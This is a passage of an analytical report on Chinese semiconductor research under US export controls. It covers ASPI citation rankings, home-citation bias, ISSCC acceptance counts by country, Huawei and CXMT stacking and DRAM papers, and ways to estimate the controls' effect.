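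### The Australian technology tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, tracks research in technologies it considers critical to national power. The US State Department helped pay to build the tracker, and the Australian government paid for part of the 2024 edition.

ASPI found a much smaller gap between China and the United States in chip research than the Observatory did. *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) credits China with 24.4% of top-decile papers on "advanced integrated circuit design and fabrication" from 2019 to 2023, the United States with 22.5%, and the third-place country with 5.6%.

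To find papers on each technology, ASPI searches the Web of Science for a list of terms. It takes the most cited 10% from each year and uses fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper equally among its authors. If an author has two employers, that author's share is split between them. For example, if a paper has five authors and one works at both a Chinese and an American university, each country gets a tenth of the paper's credit from that author.

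ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) adds a second measure, the H-index, which is the largest number h for which a country has h papers with at least h citations each. ASPI considers a race too close to call if different countries lead on the two measures.

China's lead is much smaller in ASPI's data than in the Observatory's earlier data, probably because ASPI covers a narrower subject. ASPI's use of fractional counting can't explain the difference, since it reduces US credit more than China's and should therefore widen China's lead. Outsiders can't check ASPI's coverage directly because ASPI keeps its search terms secret to stop countries and institutions from manipulating the results.

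China's lead is much larger in some related subjects. It had 42.6% of top-decile papers on wide-bandgap semiconductors, materials such as gallium nitride that can handle high voltages, while the runner-up had 17.6%. In AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, China had 30.9% and the runner-up 14.0%. A broad definition of chip research that includes a lot of materials science will therefore show a larger Chinese lead than one limited to advanced integrated circuits.

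The tracker also helps to date China's rise. In 2003 the United States published 35 times as many top-decile papers on advanced chips as China did. Wong Leung and colleagues say in one passage that China overtook the United States in 2020 and in another that it did so in 2021. Both dates are before the October 2022 controls and only a year or two after Huawei's listing, too soon for the listing to have changed the ranking much. China had been gaining since the early 2010s, so the controls are unlikely to have caused it to take the lead.

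Research rankings can differ widely from industrial strength. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips but ranked seventh for top-decile papers. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, fell from second place in 2003–2007 to 20th in 2019–2023, partly because the electronics company Philips cut back its semiconductor research. Among institutions, the Georgia Institute of Technology ranked first and TSMC ranked 20th.

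ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The risk is "high" if one country has at least eight of the ten leading institutions and at least three times as many top-decile papers as its nearest rival. For advanced chips, the leading country had four of the ten institutions and 1.1 times as many top-decile papers, so ASPI rated the risk "low".

The latest edition, released in March 2026, covers papers from 2021 to 2025. China leads in 69 of its 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous edition, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. China's share of top-decile papers on wide-bandgap semiconductors has reached 51.7%. ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot* puts AI hardware and accelerators in the high-risk category as well. The March article gives no new share for advanced chip design and fabrication.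 China presumably still leads that field, since neither this article nor The Strategist's 2025 article of the same title, on the previous edition, reports a change of leader.

### How citations can mislead

Researchers often cite colleagues they know or whose work they hear about at conferences, and many of these colleagues work in the same country. Wang Yanbo, who studies science policy at the University of Hong Kong, argues that ASPI's approach may therefore favour countries with many researchers (You, 2025, *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*). ASPI tries to limit the problem by leaving out the separate Chinese and Russian citation databases. This removes some domestic citations, but Chinese papers in the main Web of Science collection can still cite one another.

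Authors' habit of citing compatriots benefits a large country even if its own authors do so no more readily than others. In a simplified example, all chip papers are equally good and have equally long reference lists. China publishes 34% of them, the United States 15%, and seventeen smaller countries 3% each. Every author is twice as likely to cite a paper from home as an equally relevant foreign one. Chinese authors then give 51% of their references to Chinese papers (2 × 34 ÷ 134), American authors give 26% to American papers, and authors in each smaller country give 6% to their own. Across all countries' references, a Chinese paper receives 13% more citations than the world average, an American paper 1% more, and a paper from a smaller country 9% fewer.

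A country's advantage from home citations grows with its share of papers. The Observatory's figures imply that China's share of chip papers rose from about 29% in 2018 to 38% in 2023, while the American share fell from 17% to 13%. With the same twofold preference for papers from home, a Chinese paper would have received 8% more citations than an equally good American one in 2018 and 16% more in 2023. Because the gap would have doubled without any change in quality, a rise in China's citation scores after the controls is weak evidence that its research improved.

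The true preference may be stronger or weaker than twofold, and it may differ by country. Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay estimated the preference in a 2024 working paper, *Paper Tiger?*, by comparing domestic citations with the number expected from each country's size. They found the largest home bias in China, overall and in nearly all the fields they studied. After they corrected for the bias, China ranked fourth for citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The ranking covers far more than chips, so China could rank higher or lower in chip research.

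China's growth has also raised the citation scores of other countries. Stahlschmidt and Hinze tested this by removing every paper with a Chinese author from the Web of Science data and recalculating the scores of 24 developed countries for 1995 to 2014. Most countries scored lower without the Chinese papers, and the difference grew over time. Chinese papers had longer reference lists, which raised the number of citations a paper needed to count as average. But many of the extra references were to papers from Asia and from scientifically advanced countries, so those papers gained more than enough citations to keep up with the higher average.

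On the same scale, Stahlschmidt and Hinze found that the median Chinese paper's score rose from zero in 1995 to more than 0.5, or half the world average, in 2014. The score needed to rank in the top tenth of Chinese papers rose from 1.5 to 2.4. These figures cover all fields. They also include citations by Chinese authors, which may account for some of the improvement.

For decades Chinese universities judged researchers largely by their papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), part of the Web of Science. According to Liu (2020), in *China's SCI-indexed publications*, many graduate students had to publish an SCI paper to get their degrees, and young academics at less prestigious universities needed as many as possible to keep their jobs and ease money worries. China's annual output of these papers rose 252% between 2010 and 2019, from 137,000 to 482,000, while American output rose 31%.

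Liu found that Chinese papers from 2009 to 2019 averaged 10.92 citations, 14% below the world average of 12.68, and that China ranked 16th among 22 large producers. Liu also found that Chinese authors had contributed to 65% of the papers in *IEEE Access*, which charges authors a fee, and warned that some publishers might lower their standards to earn more from such fees.

Pressure to publish produces extra weak papers, which lower a country's citations per paper and its top-decile rate. But their references add citations to stronger papers, especially those from the same country. They also enlarge the top decile, since every 1,000 uncited papers add 100 places that better papers from any country can fill.

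In early 2020, China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop basing evaluations on SCI papers. This reform came less than a year after Huawei's listing and could have changed how much researchers published and where. A study that compares Chinese papers before and after the first controls could easily mistake the reform's effects for those of the controls. Comparing chip research with other Chinese fields would help, since the reform applied to all of them.

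Paper mills are businesses that produce fraudulent or very poor manuscripts and sell authorship of them. China's Supreme People's Court called for a crackdown on them in December 2024, according to Asia Times. Their papers inflate publication counts and, if rarely cited, lower the average number of citations per paper. Mills can also plant references to their customers' other work, which would raise the customers' citation counts. There is no good estimate of how many chip papers come from mills, so nobody can correct the country figures for them with much confidence.

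These biases probably don't overturn China's lead in top-decile papers under the Observatory's broad definition. If the American count stayed the same, China would have to lose about 56% of its top-decile papers to fall level with the United States. Under ASPI's narrower definition, China would lose its lead if its credit fell by 8%, and correcting for home citing alone could reduce it that much. The same correction could also push China's top-decile rate below the American rate in the Observatory's earlier data. Citations can't settle such close comparisons, so they are worth checking against a different test of quality, such as whether expert reviewers accept papers for the most selective chip conferences.

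## Chinese papers at the leading chip conferences

Many chip engineers send their best work to a conference instead of a journal. The most prestigious conference for chip design is the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), which meets in San Francisco every February. Its reviewers accepted 279 of the 1,029 papers submitted for the 2027 meeting (27%), according to Newtalk's *2027國際固態電路研討會 台灣10篇論文入選* (2026).

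Having many colleagues at home should help a Chinese laboratory less in getting papers into ISSCC than in collecting citations. Citations build up over years and can come from any author, for any reason. ISSCC's specialist reviewers judge a paper before anyone can cite it and without seeing the authors' names. Under the rules in ISSCC's *Paper Submission*, they mark down papers that reveal those names.

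According to ISSCC's *Topics of Interest*, the organisers look for outstanding innovation or for significance, such as use in a high-volume product or a better result on a standard performance measure. They normally expect authors to support such claims with measurements on a real chip, and invite some to demonstrate the working circuit at the conference.

Peer selection has weaknesses too. Reviewers in a small field can sometimes guess who wrote a paper, and a barely accepted paper counts as much as the year's best. A country's total still depends on how many papers its researchers submit.

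Two other conferences have similar standing. The International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), held each December, covers the devices that make up circuits, including new transistors, memory cells and materials, and how to manufacture them. The VLSI Symposium, held each June, covers manufacturing technology and circuits. (VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, an old term for putting many transistors on one chip.) A team with a new kind of transistor would probably submit to IEDM, while a team that built a better amplifier from ordinary transistors would submit to ISSCC.

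### China's share at the three conferences up to 2020

*Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2021), a report by the Berlin think tank Interface, then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, counted the papers at all three conferences from 1995 to 2020. Chinese institutions contributed to three papers in 2005. Their share reached about 4% in 2015 and 10% in 2020, when China passed Japan. Japan's share had fallen from almost 40% in 1995. The United States averaged more than 40% over the period.

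China's 10% share was much lower than its share of highly cited papers, where it was then overtaking the United States on ASPI's measure. One likely reason is that many papers at these conferences come from companies, and most of the leading chip companies were outside China.

Almost half of the Chinese conference papers had a co-author in Europe or the United States. Interface used full counting, which gives each country full credit for a joint paper. If China had shared the credit for half of its papers equally with one other country, its 10% share would have been 7.5%. European institutions contributed to 164 papers in 2020, a quarter of the total, which implies about 660 papers overall and about 66 from China. Eleven of the Chinese papers had European co-authors. If almost half of China's papers in 2020 still had European or American co-authors, most of those joint papers must have had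 American ones.

Counts of papers by country are hard to find for IEDM and the VLSI Symposium since 2020. The VLSI Symposium (2024) published a list of its accepted papers with an author's affiliation beside each title, but not a total for each country. The missing counts matter most for IEDM, because its research on new devices and manufacturing methods depends more directly on the equipment that the United States has restricted. ISSCC is much better documented, because its regional committees announce the results to the press every November.

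### ISSCC papers by country since 2022

The table is compiled from reports of those announcements. A dash marks a missing figure, and 2024 is missing altogether.

| Conference | All accepted papers | China | China's share | United States | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | about 200 | 29 | 14.5% | about 70 | 41 | – |
| February 2023 | 198 | 59 | 29.8% | 40 or 42 | 32 | at least 11 |
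| February 2025 | – | 92 | – | – | – | – |
| February 2026 | 257 | 96 | 37.4% | about 50 | about 50 | – |
| February 2027 | 279 | 124 | 44.4% | 49 | 45 | 10 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. For 2022, Chen, of the trade outlet JW Insights, reports 29 papers for China but gives the American total only as a 35% share. For 2023, TheElec, a South Korean trade publication, gives the United States 42 papers, but *China has more ISSCC papers accepted than any other country* (2022) gives it 40. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Chip Ban, U.S. Trails China in Published Research Papers* attributes the 42 to North America, so that figure may include two Canadian papers. South Korea's 2022 total is calculated from a Nikkei Asia report, quoted in Slashdot's *China Tops US To Take Research Crown At Global Chip Conference*, that the country had nine fewer papers in 2023 than in 2022.

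The figure for 2025 is the least reliable because it comes from Academic Jobs, a recruitment site that misdates the 59 papers to 2022 and gives the total for 2026 as 246. Two Chinese universities with papers at the 2026 conference give that total as 257. The 246 may be the total for 2025, in which case China's share was about 37% in both years. A Chinese total of around 92 for 2025 is at least plausible, since Peking University's *PKU crowned with laurels at ISSCC 2025* (2025) reports 15 papers from that university alone, up from six in 2023.

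Chuang and Hsiao report in *China submits 96 papers to top chip design conference* that China's paper count for 2026 is nearly double that of either the United States or South Korea, which implies about 50 papers for each.

The Chinese totals for 2023 and 2027 include Hong Kong and Macau. The 2026 total probably does too, because at their Chinese press conference the organisers credit a paper to China if the first author's main institution is in the mainland, Hong Kong or Macau (Tang, 2025, *Four Papers from the School of Information Science and Engineering, Southeast University*). If the 96 papers for 2026 were from the mainland alone, the like-for-like rise to 124 in 2027 would be smaller. The organisers' rule credits each paper to one country, while Interface's full counting can credit it to several, so Interface's 10% for 2020 and the 14.5% for 2022 aren't comparable.

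Including Macau and Hong Kong makes a large difference to China's paper count at ISSCC 2023. *Analysis of technical hotspots in ISSCC 2023 domestic papers* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that 15 of the 59 Chinese papers came from the University of Macau, more than from any other Chinese institution, and one came from Hong Kong. The mainland had 43, barely more than the United States.

Between 2022 and 2023 China gained 30 papers and the United States lost about as many. The research strength of two large countries doesn't normally change that much in a year, so one or both of these years were probably unusual. The counts also vary by chance. If each of 460 submissions has an independent 27% chance of acceptance, the number accepted will typically vary by nine or ten from one year to the next. That variation could easily account for the rise from 92 to 96, but not for the rise from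 59 to 124 over four years.

The number of American papers has risen along with China's since 2023, though by much less. The conference accepted 81 more papers for 2027 than for 2023. China's total rose by 65, South Korea's by 13 and the United States' by seven or nine, while the American share fell from about 21% to 18%. The conference also became more selective over these years, with the acceptance rate falling from 31% to 27% as submissions rose from 629 to 1,029.

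China's lead comes mainly from the number of papers it submits. Chinese teams submitted 460 papers to ISSCC 2027, 45% of the total, according to DIGITIMES's *ISSCC 2027台灣10篇論文入選 NVIDIA高速LPU將引領風騷* (2026). They wrote 44% of the accepted papers. Their acceptance rate was 27%, the same as for the rest of the world, while Taiwan's was 17%. The Observatory's earlier citation data had a similar pattern.

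The 460 submissions may not include those from Hong Kong and Macau. If those two territories submitted another 60, China's acceptance rate would be 24% and the rest of the world's 30%, but China would still have had more than twice as many papers accepted as any other country. Chinese teams submitted hundreds of papers to a conference that normally expects a working chip, and reviewers who did not know where the papers came from accepted about a quarter of them. Paper mills and citations from other Chinese researchers can't easily produce that result.

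ISSCC also selected 70 of its accepted papers for 2026 as highlights. Of these, 24 came from China, including 16 from the mainland, according to SUSTech (2025), a university in Shenzhen. China had 34% of the highlights and 37% of all accepted papers. It would have had about two more highlights if the shares had been equal.

### When the authors submitted their papers

News of the 59 papers came out in November 2022, a few weeks after the United States introduced its October rules, and Tom's Hardware presented China's lead as a success despite sanctions. Because of the announcement date, some later accounts assign the papers to 2022, although the conference took place in February 2023.

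The October rules cannot have caused China's total to double from 29 to 59, because the teams had finished the work a month before BIS issued the rules. *IEEE calls for ISSCC 2022 papers* (2022), which despite its title is about the 2023 conference, gives the submission deadline as 7 September 2022. Any study of the rules' effect should treat the 59 papers as part of the "before" period.

Li and colleagues found that 54 of the 59 papers acknowledged grants, including 33 from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and 19 from the country's national programme for key research and development. A team needs funding before it can have a chip made, so these grants were not a response to the October rules either. The controls of 2019 and 2020 came early enough to have had some influence, but the best known of them targeted Huawei, and nearly all of the 59 papers came from universities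 and research institutes.

Later conferences give the rules more time to show an effect.

| Conference | Submission deadline | Time from the rules of 7 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ISSCC 2023 | 7 September 2022 | 1 month before |
| ISSCC 2025 | 4 September 2024 | 23 months after |
| ISSCC 2026 | 3 September 2025 | 35 months after |
| ISSCC 2027 | 9 September 2026 | 47 months after |

A team that began a two-year project on the day BIS issued the rules would have just missed the deadline for ISSCC 2025 and been ready for 2026. A three-year project would have been ready for 2027. Work on a real chip often takes that long, so many of the Chinese papers from 2025 probably began before the rules, and 2027 is the first year in which most of the work is likely to have started after them. China had its highest total in 2027, so the rules have not visibly reduced the number of Chinese papers at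 ISSCC. The total was already rising steeply before the rules, and any estimate of whether it would have grown faster or slower without them depends on that earlier trend.

ISSCC papers are also a poor measure of the damage the rules were meant to do. Li and colleagues describe chips made in 65-, 40-, 28- and 22-nanometre processes, all older than the 16- and 14-nanometre generation at which the restrictions on processor manufacturing began. More recent papers also describe chips made in old processes, including a 28-nanometre chip for solving logic problems that Peking University presented in 2025 and a 55-nanometre image-processing chip among SUSTech's papers for 2026. Chinese designers could therefore lose access to the newest fabs and still publish at ISSCC.

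Future counts for the other two conferences will also need to account for submission deadlines. The deadline for IEDM's December 2022 meeting was 14 July, also before the rules, according to Medical Design & Development's *IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting Announces 2022 Call for Papers*. The first IEDM deadline after the rules was 13 July 2023, according to IEDM's *Call for Papers*. The VLSI Symposium's first deadline after the rules was for its June 2023 meeting. That deadline was apparently 1 February, the date attached to 3D InCites' *The 2023 Symposium on VLSI Technology & Circuits Announces Call for Papers* (2022). This was less than four months after the rules, too soon for them to have affected much of the research.

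### Universities and companies

Universities and research institutes led 58 of the 59 Chinese papers in 2023, 11 of them with a company as a partner. The image-sensor maker OmniVision led the other one. In the same year Samsung had eight papers, Intel six and TSMC two.

Li and colleagues found Chinese papers in 23 of the conference's 34 sessions, including all four papers in a session on generating high-frequency signals. They found none in the sessions on notable new processors and high-density memory, where companies with products to present have an advantage. The Chinese total for 2023 is therefore good evidence about university circuit design but provides very little evidence about Chinese industry.

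Foreign partners were also rarer than in Interface's earlier count, which found European or American co-authors on almost half of China's papers. Seventeen of the 59 ISSCC papers had a foreign partner, but 15 of these were the University of Macau's, all written with the University of Lisbon. The other 44 Chinese papers included one with Columbia University in New York and one with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Part of the difference arises because Li and colleagues left out papers that a foreign institution led and a Chinese one joined. They also covered one conference instead of three. Still, most of the mainland's ISSCC papers in 2023 had no foreign co-author, and researchers had submitted them before the October rules could discourage collaboration.

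There is no full breakdown of the later Chinese totals into university and company papers. Of the 70 highlighted papers from all countries in 2026, 46 came from universities, 22 from companies and two from research institutes. Five of Taiwan's ten papers for 2027 are from companies, three from TSMC and two from the chip designer MediaTek. Huawei has four papers in the draft programme for the same conference, mostly on stacking chips and memory, according to 凤凰网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026). Those four papers are 3% of the Chinese total.

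## Which chip technologies Chinese researchers are working on

Photonics, chip stacking and similar technologies could improve chips without smaller transistors, and some of them work with equipment that China already has. Sunny Grimm argued in the Tom's Hardware article *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export bans* that Chinese researchers have moved toward these technologies. Grimm wrote that brain-like chips and chips that use light make up the "lion's share" of recent Chinese chip research, and that the US rules do not cover them.

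The Emerging Technology Observatory figures that Grimm relied on do not support this claim. China's 34% share is of all chip papers, and the Observatory's list of growing topics covers research worldwide. Neither shows whether research on these technologies grew faster in China than elsewhere after the controls.

### Finding topics with the Map of Science

The Observatory's Map of Science groups papers that often cite one another into clusters, so papers on light-based processors can end up together even if half never use the word "photonics".

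For the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research*, an analyst narrowed nearly 86,000 clusters of papers down to 28. The analyst first selected 517 large, fast-growing clusters, each with at least 1,000 papers from the previous five years and a higher proportion of recent papers than 75% of all clusters. The analyst then used the Map's subject filter to keep only those in which at least 10% of recent papers were about chips. Many of the remaining 28 dealt with ways to improve chips as silicon transistors approach their physical limits, including neuromorphic computing and photonics.

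A cluster can pass the 10% threshold even if nine in ten of its papers are about something else, such as lasers for telephone networks. The Observatory also did not publish China's share of the 28 clusters, so the clusters show which topics were growing worldwide but not which ones Chinese researchers concentrated on.

Researchers could calculate China's shares from the Emerging Technology Observatory's public dataset, which lists authors' countries for each cluster, but they would no longer find the same 28 clusters. The old method could place a paper among unrelated work because it had cited some of it. In December 2025 the Observatory began to combine citations with similarities in the wording of titles and abstracts. Its software now looks for groups of papers with many links inside the group and few to the outside, and ignores links that produce different groups each time it runs. The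 Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* says that the nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones.

Current shares would not show whether research has changed direction. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes the Map as a snapshot that cannot show how a field's participants or ideas have changed. The Map also has the same gaps in its coverage of Chinese journals and recent years as the Observatory's paper counts.

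Chinese researchers published 476 papers on optical chips in 2025, more than those in any other country and ten times as many as in 2017, according to a *Nature* analysis reported by thetimes.gr (2026). That is average growth of about a third each year. Chinese chip research as a whole grew by only 41% between 2018 and 2023 in the Observatory's earlier data, so optical chips almost certainly gained a larger share of it. The 476 papers still equal only about 1.5% of China's yearly output under the Observatory's earlier, broad definition of chip research, or 14% under its newer, narrow one.

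### How the alternative technologies work

Conventional computers keep memory and processor separate and spend much of their time and energy moving data between them. In *2022 roadmap on neuromorphic devices and applications research in China*, Wan (2022) identifies this separation as a reason these computers are hard to make more energy-efficient.

**Neuromorphic chips** imitate nerve cells. They have many small units, which store the strengths of their own connections and send short pulses to one another. A unit that receives no pulses does almost nothing, so the chip can save power when little in its input changes. The saving comes from the layout and the way the units communicate, so designers can achieve it with older transistors. Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip, which its designers described in *Nature* in 2019, used a 28-nanometre process.

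**Compute-in-memory** chips do arithmetic where they store the data. Many use memristors, components whose electrical resistance engineers can set and which keep that setting. The designer arranges them in a grid, stores one number in each as a conductance G (how easily current flows), and applies the input numbers as voltages V. Each memristor passes a current of G × V, and the currents in a column add up:

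I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

The grid therefore does in one step the multiplications and additions that an ordinary processor does one at a time. AI models consist largely of these calculations. Jiang, Xi and colleagues at Tsinghua review chips that use the method for neural networks and signal processing. The method's weakness is precision, because no two memristors behave exactly alike. Manufacturers can add memristors above the transistors of an older chip. Much of the research concerns memristor materials, and *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* (Wang, 2025) compares four families of them.

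**Photonic chips** guide light through channels on a piece of silicon. Their most immediate use is to replace copper connections between processors and memory, according to *Controlling Light*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Some also calculate with light. They encode numbers in beams and shift the timing of the waves so that the beams strengthen or cancel each other when they meet. The brightness of the resulting light gives the answer.

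The light in photonic chips usually has a wavelength of more than 1,000 nanometres, so the channels that carry it are hundreds of nanometres wide and do not need the finest lithography. SMIC made Tsinghua's ACCEL, a chip for computer vision, on a 180-nanometre process that is decades old. But a photonic processor also needs ordinary electronics to control it. CSIS reports that the American company Lightmatter combined 90-nanometre photonics with 12-nanometre electronics, and the electronics fall within the range that the October 2022 rules restrict. Photonic processors can do only a few kinds of calculation, and CSIS judged that optical computers might be decades away. A review by the Chinese Academy of Sciences says that China's silicon photonics lacks core design software and trails the world's best in manufacturing.

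**Two-dimensional materials** are sheets one or a few atoms thick. Very short silicon transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Researchers want to replace the silicon with these sheets because a thinner channel is easier to shut off. Graphene conducts too well to switch off properly, so many researchers instead study transition metal dichalcogenides, a group of compounds that includes molybdenum disulphide. A university can make a few test transistors with modest tools, but to compete with the best silicon chips, a manufacturer would have to make billions of very small ones, which would still require advanced lithography.

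**Chip stacking** puts circuits on top of one another. In hybrid bonding, a manufacturer polishes two wafers, presses them together and heats them so that the insulating surfaces fuse and the copper pads join. Stacking works with any process node but needs precise alignment. Huawei's method requires pads less than 2 micrometres apart and an alignment error below 0.5 micrometres, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era*.

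Stacking also uses more silicon than shrinking transistors, because it adds wafers instead of fitting more transistors on each one. Defects also accumulate across layers when a manufacturer bonds whole wafers, because it cannot discard the bad chips first. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work, only 59% of five-layer stacks will work (0.9⁵), unless the design includes spare circuits.

### Huawei and CXMT at ISSCC 2027

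The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, which gives the company a strong reason to stack chips. All four of Huawei's papers in the draft programme for ISSCC 2027 are about stacked chips or circuits that support them.

One paper describes a phone processor that uses a method Huawei calls LogicFolding. Huawei's engineers divide individual blocks of the processor between layers instead of stacking complete blocks. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, Huawei says this fits 55% more transistors into a given area and cuts power use by 41% at the same performance, without a newer process node.

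Stacked circuits can overheat because heat cannot easily escape from the inner layers. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, addressed this problem in a September 2026 paper. *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically* (Zhou, 2026) recounts her argument that a modern phone chip uses much of its power to send signals along wires. Folding the circuit into stacked layers shortens these wires, and she reported that Huawei's first folded chip ran cooler than the flat one before it.

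Another paper describes a custom form of high-bandwidth memory made from five bonded wafers, with built-in control circuits. It has 64 channels and 4,096 data connections, twice as many of each as the HBM4 memory that Samsung presented in 2026. Samsung reached 3.3 terabytes per second by running each connection at 13 gigabits per second. With twice as many connections, Huawei could match that at 6.5 gigabits per second each. 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*, notes that the programme does not list Huawei's actual speed.

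The export controls are a likely motive for this work. According to figures 李 quotes, SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron earned nearly all the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the second quarter of 2026. The United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. Huawei's other two papers cover a stacked power regulator for AI processors and a timing circuit for fast data links.

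ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker, will present a 32-gigabit chip of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. A DRAM cell stores one bit with a transistor and a capacitor. A conventional cell has a horizontal transistor and occupies 6F², where F is the size of the smallest feature a fab can make. CXMT stands the transistor upright, which shrinks the cell by a third, to 4F². It then bonds the wafer to a second one with copper connections.

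Yang Jun-mo, of South Korea's National NanoFab Center, estimates that CXMT's cell would have an area of 888 square nanometres, still larger than the 726 of the conventional cells Samsung and SK Hynix already make (Moon, 2026, *China's CXMT to showcase next-gen DRAM research alongside SK hynix*). These areas imply that the minimum feature size, F, is about 15 nanometres for CXMT's 4F² cell (√(888 ÷ 4)) and 11 for the Korean companies' 6F² cells (√(726 ÷ 6)).

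With 15-nanometre features and a conventional layout, CXMT's cell would occupy 1,332 square nanometres. The upright transistor therefore closes nearly three-quarters of the gap that CXMT's coarser manufacturing creates. A company without the best lithography machines has good reason to adopt the design early. CXMT is also still shrinking its features. *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone* (Shilov, 2026) describes a new generation made with quadruple patterning, in which a fab repeats deposition and etching steps to turn each line printed by its lithography machine into four finer ones.

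### Similar research outside China

Samsung and SK Hynix can buy lithography machines that CXMT cannot, yet they presented upright-transistor memory first.

| Company | Conference | Chip | How the layers are joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | VLSI Symposium 2025 | Memory cells above their control circuits | Hybrid bonding |
| Samsung | ISSCC 2026 | 16-gigabit DRAM, same arrangement | Hybrid bonding |
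| SK Hynix | ISSCC 2027 | 16-gigabit DRAM | Fusion bonding, with vertical connections through the silicon |
| CXMT | ISSCC 2027 | 32-gigabit DRAM | Hybrid bonding with copper |

Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) report in *ISSCC 2026* that Samsung cut the share of the area taken up by its control circuits from 17.0% to 2.7% by placing them under the memory cells. Samsung also found that the upright transistors leaked charge and so held data for less time. Moon reports that Kim Bong-jin, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, said it was "virtually impossible" to tell CXMT's papers from those of Samsung or SK Hynix in ISSCC's blind review.

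The companies differ more in how heavily they rely on the 4F-squared design. CXMT has based its next generation of memory on it. SK Hynix is developing it for later use while continuing to refine the conventional cell. Micron has rejected it, arguing that the difficulty of shrinking the capacitors cancels out the cost savings, according to DIGITIMES's *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026). The controls may therefore have affected which designs CXMT commits to more than which ones its engineers study.

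Huawei's stacking also has precedents. LogicFolding resembles a technology that TSMC proposed in 2018 and put into mass production in 2022, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, Intel presented circuits that place one type of transistor directly on top of the other, according to the symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). TSMC and Intel, which did not need a way around US controls, use stacking because each reduction in transistor size costs more and improves chips less. Huawei and CXMT account for only six of China's 124 accepted papers, too few to represent Chinese chip research as a whole.

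Photonics has a similar history. Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* traces the surge of interest in optical AI chips to a 2017 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That same year, two years before Huawei's listing, China's industry ministry published a plan for devices that combine light and electronics. The US military's research agency began work on integrated photonic chips in 2019 and the European Union followed in 2020, according to All About Industries' *Photonics as a potential blockade breaker in China*.

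Some Chinese investors and officials had restrictions in mind when they promoted alternative chips. *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, dates Beijing's investment in these chips to the late 2010s and says it was meant to overtake foreign rivals and get round limits on chip-making equipment. In 2020 the head of Lightelligence, an American photonics company with Chinese funding, promoted photonics in Suzhou as unrestricted and able to give 28-nanometre chips the performance of 7-nanometre ones. In March 2023 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese government-backed think tank, said photonics could let China "change lanes and overtake". Such statements are good evidence of motive, but they don't show how many researchers changed topic.

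China might have favoured these fields even without export controls, because there is less of a lead to make up in a new field. Wang Yanbo, the Hong Kong researcher who questioned ASPI's citation rankings, told You that China is more likely to lead in new technologies, where it has concentrated its efforts, than in established ones such as semiconductors.

### The data that would settle the question

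Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring each topic's share of chip papers in China and in other countries, before and after the controls:

extra shift in China = (China's share after − China's share before) − (share elsewhere after − share elsewhere before)

In a hypothetical example, photonics rises from 4% to 9% of chip papers in China and from 4% to 7% elsewhere. Because the share also rose three points elsewhere, the controls could explain at most about two points of China's five-point rise. They might explain less if Chinese photonics was already growing faster before 2019, so the data would need to start several years earlier. Analysts would also need to define each topic the same way throughout and allow for the delay between research and publication.

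A more precise test would use the process nodes reported in papers to check whether Chinese researchers, more than researchers elsewhere, moved away from topics that need advanced manufacturing.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for chips. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020) made a similar one for artificial intelligence in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, using 60 years of abstracts from the Scopus database. They found that China's research topics tended to lag behind America's between 2000 and 2010, and that the two later converged. If chip research followed the same pattern, a Chinese turn to photonics after 2019 could be a delayed version of an earlier American one. Anyone who compared the two countries only in the same years would then wrongly attribute the turn to the controls.

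*Nature*'s count of optical-chip papers is the closest available data for chips, but the published comparison gives China's figures only for 2017 and 2025 and no growth rate for any other country. The tenfold rise between those years could equally reflect a jump after the October 2022 rules or steady growth that began before the US added Huawei to its Entity List.

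## Separating the effect of the controls from the existing trend

The effect of the controls on Chinese chip research output is the difference between the number of papers Chinese researchers published and the number they would have published without the controls. Analysts can roughly count the first using publication databases, but they have to estimate the second, called the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it. The controls could have reduced Chinese output even if it rose every year, because it might have risen faster without them.

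### The short time since the October 2022 rules

The headline of the Tom's Hardware article on the Emerging Technology Observatory's count ended with "trade war fuels a research wave". The count covers January 2018 to December 2023. The October 2022 rules applied for less than 15 of those 72 months, and 2023 was the only full calendar year under them.

Publication lag uses up most of that time. If a team started a project on the day BIS issued the rules and published a year later, its paper came out in October 2023. Such papers could appear only in the last three months of the count, or 4% of the period. A paper from a two-year project would have come out after the count ended.

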